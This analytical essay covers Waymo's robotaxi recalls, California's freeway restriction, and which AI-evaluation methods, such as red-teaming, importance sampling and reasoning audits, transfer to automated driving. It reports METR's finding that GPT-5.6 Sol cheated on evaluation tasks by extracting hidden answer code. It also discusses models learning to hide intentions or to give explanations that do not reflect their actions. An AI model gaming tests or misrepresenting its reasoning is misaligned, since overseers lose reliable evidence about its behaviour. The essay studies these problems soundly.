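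Waymo's other November recall shows how long this can take. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand stopped a Waymo at an intersection. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car, which moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on November 6, but did not file the recall until November 19. AutoSpies reports that Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle hand signals, which partly explains the delay. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

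A completed recall doesn't show that the fix works. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the June recall, requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly count the vehicles that have received the remedy. Waymo's whole fleet had received it by the end of June, but its cars were entering closed lanes again in the autumn.

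In its school-bus recall, Waymo stated that every affected car already had the corrected software (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Eleven months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the fix, according to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This may reflect a real improvement, but it could also be because schools close for the summer and police can't cite violations that nobody reports.

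A recall can also limit where cars drive while engineers work on a permanent fix. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, 2026. NHTSA accepted these changes as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the final remedy. The interim limits were evidently not enough. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

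In California, an open recall of an ADS is also a ground for immediate suspension, so the DMV could stop every car covered by the closed-lane recall from driving itself anywhere in the state. That includes city streets, where a defect involving closed freeway lanes does no harm. The DMV has sensibly not done so, but the rule gives a company a reason to delay reporting a defect until it has a fix. The DMV should announce that it will use this power only when recalled cars keep driving in the conditions that make the defect dangerous.

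### What evidence should reopen the freeways?

Section 228.22 allows a manufacturer to ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data "describing how the deficiencies precipitating the restriction have been addressed". CBS News reported that the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not announced how much evidence it wants or when it will decide.

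A description of new software should not be enough evidence, because Waymo had already given NHTSA one in July. Each fix so far also seems to have addressed only the failures Waymo had already seen. The cars missed closure signs on ramps in April, drove between cones in May after Waymo had acted on the first problem, and entered more closed lanes in the autumn after the June update. The DMV could ask for four kinds of evidence, each of which makes up for a weakness in another.

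| Evidence | What Waymo would have to show | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of past failures | The new software stays out of the closed lane in recordings of every known entry since April | Engineers may have adjusted the software to these cases |
| Unfamiliar scenarios | The car handles closures that the DMV's experts choose, in simulation and on a track | A simulator may represent cones, lights or workers badly |
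| Supervised encounters | Cars with test drivers pass thousands of real closures without trying to enter one | The closures may all look alike |
| A limited return | A few driverless cars use some freeways at set hours without an entry | A small fleet encounters few closures |

The DMV should require enough supervised encounters that the faulty software would almost certainly have failed. To set that number, it needs to know how many closures Waymo's cars encountered between October 1 and November 9, a figure only Waymo has. If the cars entered 11 of 11,000 closures, the failure rate was one in 1,000, and the faulty software would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 closures without entering one. If they entered 11 of 110,000, the rate was one in 10,000. The faulty software would then get through 3,000 closures about 74 percent of the time, so the DMV should ask for 30,000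 instead.

Supervised miles would be a much worse target than encounters with lane closures. A hundred cars driving at 60 miles per hour cover 25,000 miles, the distance California requires before a permit amendment, in just over four hours, and they might meet very few closures in that time. California's transport department publishes planned lane closures, so Waymo could send its test cars to them every night. If 100 cars each passed five closures a night, they would reach 3,000 encounters in six nights and 30,000 in two months. The DMV should also set a minimum number of different layouts, or the cars could pass the same few closures hundreds of times.

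A test driver should take over before the car reaches the workers, so the fact that the car never entered a closure would prove little about whether it would have stayed out on its own. Each takeover near a closure should count as a failure if the log shows that the car was about to enter. The DMV's experts, not Waymo's engineers, should decide unclear cases.

Traffic breaks are too rare for this method, but the Highway Patrol could stage them on a closed road. If the cars responded correctly 59 times in a row, the Patrol could rule out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is a lenient standard, but the faulty response on Interstate 280 may have been common enough for such a test to catch.

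The DMV should also check whether the fix creates new dangers. The June update gave construction zones priority over other hazards, and a car that puts avoiding cones first might brake suddenly or fail to steer around a stopped vehicle. Waymo should also report how often its cars braked hard near cones, and should rerun its older tests for stopped vehicles and debris. All results should come from the software version that will run in service.

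The DMV could then reopen the freeways in stages, since its rules let it limit the fleet, roads and hours. Many road crews work at night, so the DMV could allow driverless trips by day while test drivers continue to supervise the cars at night. It should announce in advance what would halt the reopening, such as any car entering a closed lane while workers are present.

### Powers in Texas and Europe

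| Place | Power over permission to drive | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation when vehicles endanger the public | Police can cite the owner of the ADS |
| EU | National authorities can require a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall vehicles | The European Commission can fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle |
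| Germany | The federal authority can withdraw approval of the vehicle, and the state authority can withdraw approval of the operating area | The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault |
| UK, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation | Fines, compliance notices, and criminal charges for false or withheld safety information |

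Texas can impose restrictions like California's, but it collects less of the information that would show when to use them. Its police, however, have a more direct sanction, the citation. Police in Austin, and in Atlanta, Georgia, cited Waymo after school districts reported that its cars had passed stopped buses, according to Education Week (2026).

The EU's maximum fine would come to €45 million for the 1,500 vehicles of one model that a manufacturer may register in a year. In Germany, if a failure is confined to one town, the state authority can withdraw permission for that area without affecting the vehicle's approval elsewhere. Britain's criminal offences are aimed at companies that hide how their cars behaved, as Cruise did in 2023.

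### Do fines, permit limits or lawsuits change what companies do?

An authority can impose a fine quickly, adjust it to the seriousness of the breach, and leave a useful service running. Research on pollution suggests that fines can also influence companies that weren't fined. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine cut violations at American pulp and paper mills across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills presumably improved because they saw that the regulator was serious.

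A company may treat a small fine as a fee for breaking a condition. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that parents at Israeli day-care centres arrived late about twice as often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. Waymo's cars have continued to park illegally in San Francisco despite thousands of parking tickets, though they might have done so more often without the tickets.

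Permit limits are likely to cost a large company more than fines. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If each brings in $20 (an invented figure), it earns about $10 million a week. A fine of $100,000 for each of the 11 closed-lane incidents would cost it less than a day's revenue. If losing access to freeways reduced revenue by only 5 percent, the lost revenue would exceed those fines after a little over two weeks and keep growing until Waymo fixed the problem.

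The loss may be larger than it appears, because freeways matter for airport trips. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, Philip Koopman called these trips a "huge fraction" of the value available to Waymo. He welcomed the order as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

A restriction also removes the danger immediately, even if the company disputes that the danger exists. The main argument against it is that riders' trips take longer and some riders will switch to human drivers, who may be more likely to crash. That argument would be strong against suspending Waymo's whole service, given its low injury rate on surface streets. It is weaker for freeways, because the research on injury rates doesn't apply there and the cars had repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

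It is hard to tell how much the November order changed Waymo's behaviour. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide the same day and filed a recall eight days later, which suggests the order had an effect beyond California. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving in April and May, apparently without an order. It may have wanted to avoid a crash, a lawsuit or bad publicity, or to act before a regulator did.

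Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, even where regulators are weak, and the sums can exceed fines. Cruise reportedly paid at least $8 million to the woman its car dragged, about four times its penalties from the authorities. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software. An EU directive also makes it easier to bring claims over defective software, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

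However, the Florida verdict came six years after the 2019 crash, and that is a slow way to correct software that changes every few weeks. Liability is also little use against a breach that injures nobody. The road workers on Route 101 were in danger on November 5, but because no car hit them, they would have had little to sue for.

A narrow permit restriction is therefore the best of the three for dangerous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Fines are better for late reports and missed deadlines, where stopping the cars would make nobody safer. Concealment deserves a much harsher response than either, because all these measures depend on information from the company. The DMV should impose a lighter restriction on a manufacturer that promptly reports its own failures and keeps its cars away from the danger than on one whose failures are exposed by a bystander's video, because otherwise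 companies will learn to report as little as they can.

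## Which methods of AI evaluation carry over?

To reopen California's freeways to Waymo, the DMV has to predict how a machine-learning system will behave in construction zones the system has never encountered. People who evaluate AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have a similar problem. An authority could use some of their methods on an automated driving system (ADS), but others would give misleading results.

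| Method | Use on AI models | Driving equivalent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | Hunt for prompts that make the model misbehave | Hunt for traffic that makes the car crash | With changes |
| Rare-failure estimation | Estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer | Estimate how often a car crashes | With changes |
| Success half the time | Find the longest tasks a model completes in half its attempts | None that a permit could use | No |
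| Scoring rules fixed in advance | Decide how to count cheating | Decide how to count takeovers and requests for help | Whole |
| Safety cases and incident reports | Argue that a model is safe, and report when it wasn't | The same, and much older | Already in use |
| Outside evaluators | Run the model and question its developer | Test the car and demand its records | With changes |
| Single benchmark score | Rank models | One overall mark for driving | No |
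| Models as graders | Mark thousands of answers | Mark thousands of video clips | Only for sorting |
| Reading the model's reasoning | Look for deception or bad reasons | Read the car's explanation of a manoeuvre | No |

### Searching for failures

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it with prompts designed to make it misbehave and learning from each attempt. The driving equivalent uses a program that controls another vehicle in a simulator and searches for moves that make the tested car crash. One version, adaptive stress testing, began as a way to test collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. It rewards the program for causing a failure and penalises it for each unlikely event involved, so the program looks for the most probable route to a crash.

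In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two simple driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway. They trained an adversary to drive the other vehicle, then replayed its most successful moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. For each controller, they found roughly 200 distinct failures in 4,000 simulated tests. These fell into about 12 patterns, such as a cut-in followed by braking, which engineers can investigate much more easily than the individual failures.

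An adversary with no limits on its behaviour can always cause a crash by swerving into the car. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore counted a crash against the software only if the other vehicle had left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the safe distance is 5 metres plus the distance the car covers in a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. At 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), that is 10 metres. With a human reaction time of one second it would be 30 metres, so the method may count crashes that no human driver could have avoided. An authority should set the reaction time itself, as it should when it decides which collisions were preventable.

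Red-teamers don't need this restriction because users could type any prompt that a red-teamer can. Driving also requires perception as well as decisions. The *Dynasto* simulator gives the controller the exact position of the other vehicle, so it could not reveal a failure to recognise cones. Zhou and colleagues found that research on generated scenarios pays too little attention to the conditions of particular operational design domains (ODDs), so the DMV would have to ask for a search on the kinds of road and in the weather that the permit allows.

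A search for failures deliberately chooses situations that cause crashes, so a car that fails one in 20 tests won't necessarily crash in one in 20 encounters on the road. As *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) explains, a crash rate weights each dangerous situation by its probability. If one situation arises every 5,000 miles and another every 2 million miles, and the car always crashes in both, the first causes 400 times as many crashes, but a list of failures would count each situation once.

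AI models can also behave in ways they usually don't. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. Neither figure gives the probability that the next answer will be harmful.

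Searching for extreme situations can also draw attention away from ordinary ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study found more than 90 percent of autonomous vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) therefore recommends that a set of generated crashes contain a realistic mix of crash types.

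Frequency matters less when someone can cause a failure on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Nobody could have predicted from traffic data how often this would happen, because it depended on how many people learned the trick. A manufacturer should fix such a failure as soon as a search finds it, just as an AI developer would fix a weakness that anyone can exploit by copying a prompt.

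### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Importance sampling is a way to turn failures found in tests into a rate. Testers make dangerous situations much more common than they are in reality, then give each resulting crash less weight to compensate. The estimated crash rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*/*q* over the tests that ended in a crash

where *n* is the number of tests, *p* is the probability of the situation on the road, and *q* is its probability in the test.

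Take a car that crashes in one of every 50 close cut-ins and never after an ordinary one. If one cut-in in 1,000 is close, the car crashes once every 50,000 cut-ins, and ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 cut-ins to produce ten crashes. Instead, the testers make half of the simulated cut-ins close. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Cut-in | Share on the road (*p*) | Share in the test (*q*) | Weight of each crash (*p*/*q*) |
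|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

A test of 1,000 cut-ins now contains about 500 close ones and produces about ten crashes. The estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. This is correct, and it took one five-hundredth as many simulations.

Angell and colleagues used this method on language models. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered version, and reweighted them. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly asking the original model.

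For cars, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan propose a two-part assessment by a third party. A competency test, modelled on the exam for a human driving licence, checks how the car handles known situations. A second test puts the car in simulated traffic based on recordings of real drivers. This test makes dangerous moves more frequent and uses importance sampling to correct for the change. It treats the car as a black box, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal its code. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Liu's group reported that a similar method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. That is strong evidence that the method saves time, but the accuracy of the estimated rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

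This dependence on traffic data is the main difference from testing language models. A computer can calculate exactly how likely a language model is to give a particular answer, so Angell and colleagues knew both *p* and *q*. Testers of robotaxis have to use recordings to estimate how likely a van driver is to cut in 8 metres ahead, and those recordings may come from another city or contain few close cut-ins. If one cut-in in 200 is close, rather than the estimated one in 1,000, the car in the example crashes once every 10,000 cut-ins, five times as often as estimated.

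The estimate also goes wrong if the car fails in situations that the testers considered safe. If low sun makes the same car also crash in one of every 20,000 ordinary cut-ins, its true crash rate is about one in 14,000. The test includes only 500 ordinary cut-ins, so it has a 97.5 percent chance of missing this problem and still giving an estimate of about one in 50,000. If one of these crashes does occur, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about one in 500. A good estimate therefore needs a margin of error, though even that can be too narrow when the test has missed a whole type of failure.

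Leaving out ordinary cut-ins would be worse, because the test could then never find the problem with the sun. Angell and colleagues state the general condition that the altered version must be able to produce every answer the original can. Testers can easily breach the driving equivalent of this condition when they use a program to predict where failures lie. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the failure region that a program had learned for a simulated drone left out some of the real failures. Keeping a good share of ordinary situations in every test reduces this danger.

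Extreme-value extrapolation uses near misses instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car passes closer than 1 metre to one cyclist in 100, closer than 0.75 metres to one in 1,000, and closer than 0.5 metres to one in 10,000. Each reduction of 0.25 metres makes the event ten times rarer, so extending the pattern to zero predicts that the car will hit one cyclist in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates similarly from a small set of questions to the many more that a model will receive in use. The forecast depends on future questions resembling past ones.

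The method assumes that a crash with a cyclist is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is reasonable if the car's steering varies a little from one pass to the next, but wrong if the car sometimes fails to detect a cyclist at all, because it may then hit one without ever having had a near miss. The method works for gradual errors, such as following too closely, but not for sudden ones, such as failing to recognise cones.

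Both methods are worth using when it would take millions of crash-free miles to prove anything. The authority should ask the manufacturer to recalculate the result with each uncertain frequency doubled, and to compare the assumed frequencies with the logs of cars in service. If the simulation uses a rate of one close cut-in per 1,000 and the fleet's logs show five, the authority can correct the estimate without running another test.

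### Success half the time

Evaluators often measure AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, by their 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the agent completes half the time. The 50 percent threshold is convenient for comparing agents because successes and failures are both common enough to count. It also suits some uses, such as programming, where the user can discard a bad attempt and run the agent again. It doesn't suit driving, because a vehicle can't undo a bad turn and try again.

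A robotaxi company that provides half a million trips a week and completes 99.9 percent of them safely would still have 500 unsafe trips a week. Evaluators also can't convert a result measured at 50 percent success into a useful figure for driving. The evaluation group METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Suppose the curve predicts 50 percent success on tasks of 11.3 hours and 80 percent on tasks a fifth as long. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, the agent would reach a failure rate of one in a million only on tasks lasting about four thousandths of a second. That figure isn't credible because it extrapolates far beyond the data, as any conversion to the reliability of a car would.

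### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

The figure of 11.3 hours comes from METR (2026), which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated on the tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which produced the 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours.

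Driving tests have doubtful cases too. In a hypothetical test, a car meets 1,000 lane closures and drives into one. The test driver takes over at five others, and a remote assistant guides the car past 24 more. The next table shows how both results change when testers count the doubtful cases differently.

| Doubtful cases count as | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Driving failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 30 in 1,000 |
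| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 1 in 971 |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | 1 in 1,000 |

A company that could choose the rule after seeing the results could make its car look 30 times better. Leaving out the doubtful cases removes the evidence that matters most. When METR left out the attempts with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and its margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Similarly, test drivers take over in the most difficult closures, so a test that ignores takeovers measures how the car handles easy ones.

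How to score help from a remote assistant depends on what the company claims. The help can count as a success if the company claims that its *service* keeps cars out of closed lanes, but it counts as a failure if the company claims that the ADS recognises closures by itself.

Fixing the rule in advance is necessary but not enough. METR already had a rule and still didn't consider any of its three figures robust, partly because the result depended on how much of the cheating it had detected. Detection is easier in driving, because a log can show every takeover and request for help, while an evaluator may have to read thousands of lines of an agent's work to notice that it cheated.

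### Safety cases and incident reports

AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute took the idea of a safety case from industries such as oil, aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for an AI model can argue that the model isn't capable enough to do a particular harm. METR reasoned partly in this way when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. A carmaker can't make this argument, because any car heavy enough to carry passengers can kill someone. The car's safety case has to show how it will behave.

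Incident reporting also came from older industries. Pilots in the United States have reported near misses to a confidential federal system since 1976. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Vehicle regulators have less to learn from AI incident reporting than AI regulators have to learn from vehicle reporting, because driving reports are easier to check than AI reports. A robotaxi's failures happen in public, where police, cameras and riders can see them, and authorities know how many miles the cars drove. An AI developer may be the only one to see an incident on its own computers. METR, for example, learned of such incidents at OpenAI because the company shared them.

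### What outside evaluators may see

Unlike AI evaluators, who can often use the system themselves but have no legal power over it, the California DMV has legal power over driverless vehicles but limited opportunity to use the driving systems itself.

| | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | California DMV's review of a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Running the system | Yes, through an online connection | Not required |
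| A version without safeguards | Yes, if "railfree" means this | Not required |
| Internal records | The model's unedited written reasoning | A description of the safety case, and more on request |
| Past incidents | Those that OpenAI chose to share | Those that the law requires companies to report, and more on request |
| Control over publication | OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post | The DMV decides, but trade secrets limit what it can release |
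| Power to stop the release | None | The DMV can refuse the permit |

METR reported that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The same caution would apply to evaluations by an outside auditor that a robotaxi company hires under similar terms.

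The DMV should adopt the kind of access AI evaluators get and keep its own powers. Testing with safeguards switched off would be especially useful for cars that have more than one. In the earlier closed-lane example, an auditor could switch off the list of closures, on a track or with a test driver on board, and see how often the cameras miss a closure on their own. European authorities already have vehicles tested before approval, so they could add this without much difficulty.

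### Single scores and automatic graders

Developers often summarise an AI model with one benchmark score, but a high overall score can't show that a car meets each of the separate conditions in its permit. The score may not even measure the ability it is named after.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in real traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The driving models among them also had to predict the car's path in the altered scene, and those that answered the questions better did not reliably predict better paths. With at most ten driving models to compare, the study could have missed a moderate connection, but the result is a good reason not to accept a written exam as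 evidence of driving skill.

AI evaluators often use another model to grade answers, because people can't read them all. Angell and colleagues used one to decide which of their models' answers were harmful. Even a grader with a small error rate can make a measurement of rare failures unreliable. If a car enters one in every 10,000 closed lanes it encounters, and a grader wrongly reports an entry in 1 percent of clips, the grader will report about 100 false entries for each real one. Importance sampling can make this worse, since a false report about an ordinary situation receives a large weight.

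Chembu and colleagues had a strong language model draft diagrams of which objects were affecting the car, and human reviewers had to correct at least one thing in 46 percent of the 3,189 diagrams. This is some evidence of how often such a model misreads traffic. Drafting a diagram is harder than marking a clip as pass or fail, so this is not the error rate of a grader, but it is still far too high for a process that could cause a company to lose its permit.

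An authority seldom needs a model to assess violations. For example, a runtime monitor can calculate from positions and times whether a car entered a closed lane. A model could rank thousands of clips by how suspicious they look, as long as a person reviews the top-ranked ones and a random sample of those classified as harmless.

### Driving models that explain themselves

Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, write a short explanation before they produce a path for the car. For example, they might write that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk and that the car will slow down. This explanation is useful as evidence to an official investigating a crash only if the stated reason actually affected the driving.

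Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models. They let each model write its explanation, changed the text (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), and had the model produce a new path from the same camera images. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking out the cameras. The table gives the results for the three models tested on the same 349 driving events. A figure of 10 percent means that the edit moved the path one tenth as much as blanking out the cameras did.

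| Model | Effect of changing the decision in the text | Effect of deleting the text | Car went to the side stated in the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 1–10% | 26% | 66 of 74 times |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2–15% | 7% | 59 of 121 times |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14–19% | Less than 1% | 71 of 155 times |

The results for Alpamayo-1.5 would worry an investigator most. The content of its text had some effect on the path, but the text gave the correct side less than half the time, which is about as good as chance. The measure of direction is crude, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right may still end up to the right of where it started. That could explain some of the mismatches, but AutoVLA did far better on the same measure.

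AutoVLA shows why checking that a model's text matches its path isn't enough. The two usually matched, so an auditor who compared them would probably have been satisfied. But deleting the text moved the path more than changing the decision stated in the text. Most likely, the camera images and driving instructions determined both the text and the path, so the two agreed without the text having much influence on the driving. In an unusual situation, the text could fail to match the path.

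Other studies found similar results. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without various inputs. Removing the written reasoning barely affected the quality of their driving plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 examples, with a person judging the explanations. The version with extra training often predicted better paths even when its explanation was no better or had become worse.

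The results show that an authority shouldn't accept a car's written explanation without a test of this kind, though they come from research models and don't show how Waymo's or Tesla's software works.

Researchers are trying to make the explanations more reliable. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model to penalise explanations that don't fit the scene, contradict themselves or don't match the path. They acknowledge that a model could pass these checks and still choose its path in a way its explanation doesn't describe. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a model on explanations taken from the internal record of a conventional, rule-based planner. These explanations accurately describe how the planner chose its path, because they list the constraints and safety checks it used. But a neural network that learns to imitate the planner's explanations and paths may still produce the two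 separately.

Reading a language model's reasoning is more useful, though also imperfect. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and considered it a good sign that OpenAI had avoided training the model on that reasoning, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. Developers do train many driving models to write their explanations, however, and a model can learn to write explanations that merely look good.

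Changing the scene is a better way to test a model's explanation than reading the explanation alone. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object named as the reason in a model's explanation, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but they did not always match the new path. In one case the explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed almost the same.

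An investigator can use this test on any ADS that can rerun a recorded scene, including one that writes no explanations. If a manufacturer claims that its car crossed a solid line to avoid a cyclist, the investigator can have the cyclist removed from the recording and rerun the scene with the same software version. If the car still crosses the line, the cyclist was probably not the reason.
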